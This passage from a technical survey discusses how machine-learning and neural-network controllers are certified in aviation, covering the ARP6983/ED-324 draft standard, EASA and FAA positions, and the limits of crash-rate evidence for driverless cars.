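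This method works with any network, since a poorly trained one only needs a larger correction table. But it doesn't cover states between the grid points. An earlier version covered them by verifying the network over boxes of states, but only for fixed aircraft speeds and one value of the time to closest approach. Even if the network agrees with the advisory table, showing that the table's advisories keep aircraft apart requires a closed-loop analysis.

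Most functions have no such table. For machine learning in general, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint standard, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. According to their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a first ballot drew about 1,800 comments, an open consultation began in August 2025, and publication was planned for June 2026. The standard has not appeared. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026, a year later than the date on an earlier version of the page.

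The first issue covers crewed and uncrewed aircraft and air traffic management. It applies only to networks that learn from labelled examples before deployment and do not change afterwards, and only to functions at level C or below. It organises development as a W made of two Vs. The first V runs from requirements through data and training to a check of the trained model. The second runs from that model to its installed version and includes a check that the two agree.

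The standard sets objectives rather than prescribing particular tools, so a proof can be one form of evidence among several. The draft deals with formal methods (mathematical proof about systems), and EUROCAE's *AI in Aviation* (2025) announces a video on how to use them under the standard. But the standard's overall approach is statistical. According to SAE International and EUROCAE's slides, "safety in ML is synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". A network can meet such an error threshold and still have a rare violation of the kind that a worst-case safety loss measures.

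These limits exclude much of the work in earlier sections. REVEL, SPICE, Canopy and the verified controllers of Wu and colleagues all use reinforcement learning, which the committee has left to a second issue of the standard. EUROCAE plans a separate report by 30 June 2027 on the standard's gaps in covering reinforcement learning. Differentiable symbolic execution learns from examples, so its training method would qualify. A collision-avoidance controller probably would not qualify however it was trained, because a wrong advisory can lead to a collision, which would likely put the function above level C.

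### EASA's position

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning its guidance on AI into rules. In March 2024 it published the second issue of its concept paper on AI, which covers systems that assist people or work with them. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI (NPA 2025-07) in response to the EU's AI Act. *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the specifications to each area of aviation.

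In June 2026, EASA (2026) released a third issue of the concept paper as a consultation draft. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not be present at all. The draft therefore begins to address reinforcement learning before the joint standard does.

In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) sets out the evidence it expects from applicants. An applicant must define the system's function and operating conditions, and show that the training data represent those conditions. The applicant must also verify performance and robustness, including in abnormal and extreme cases, and monitor the system in service. EASA holds that AI must not lower safety expectations and that the effort should match the risk.

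The same paper proposes a rule for AI-based tools that approved organisations use in their own work. A tool may not need qualification, the formal check that it is fit for its purpose, if someone fully and independently verifies its output. Otherwise, it needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. This rule would favour arrangements like FORGE, where a language model writes the controller and separate verifiers check it, provided the checks cover everything that matters.

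EASA has also studied proofs about networks directly, in a 2023 project with Collins Aerospace. *IPC Project ForMuLA* found that formal methods can help show that a network is stable and robust and behaves as intended. The test network predicts how much longer a mechanical bearing will last. It supports maintenance on the ground and does not control anything in flight. The project concluded that the tools need to handle larger networks before they are ready for general use.

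### What has reached approval

Of the systems Bezzecchi and colleagues discuss, a cruise-level adviser from Collins Aerospace comes closest to an approved system of this kind. A small network replaces a slow calculation and suggests a fuel- or time-saving altitude to the pilot, who decides whether to follow it. Collins deliberately chose a function at level D.

 

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed with Collins that the evidence of compliance would consist of a description of the network and its operating conditions, records of the training data and procedure, and test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues do not describe any certified product whose training used a verifier's bounds or verdict, or sampled program paths. They report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first exclude levels A and B and is still exploring formal methods as a means of compliance.

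The FAA is also concerned that the joint standard concentrates more on the development process than on the finished system. The FAA wants evidence about the deployed network itself, such as its expected error, the confidence in that estimate and its sensitivity to small changes in input. A proof about the installed code could supply the evidence about sensitivity, but the other two measures are statistical.

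### Evidence from the road

The main public evidence about the safety of driverless cars comes from their driving records. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has long published analyses in which its cars have fewer injury crashes than human drivers over the same distance.

This kind of evidence requires no plant model and no assumed limit on camera errors. The cars drove among real people with their real sensors, processors, code and brakes, so the injury count includes any failure of these parts that led to an injury. No proof in the earlier sections covers a system of that size.

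A crash rate is an average over the roads, weather and software of the period it covers, and it gives little information about very rare events. A type of crash that happens once in 100 million miles would occur twice on average in 200 million miles, but about one in seven records of that length would contain none.

A crash rate also omits dangerous behaviour that doesn't cause a crash. If a driverless car enters a stretch of freeway closed for construction and leaves without hitting anything, the injury-crash rate doesn't change, although the same mistake could kill a road worker another time.

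A proof that the car keeps a safe distance would not prevent this, because a car can keep its distance and still drive into a closed lane. Engineers would also have to specify that the car never enters a closed lane, and proving that would require an upper limit on how often the cameras fail to recognise a closure. They can only estimate that limit from data, including data on unusual closures that the cars have rarely encountered.
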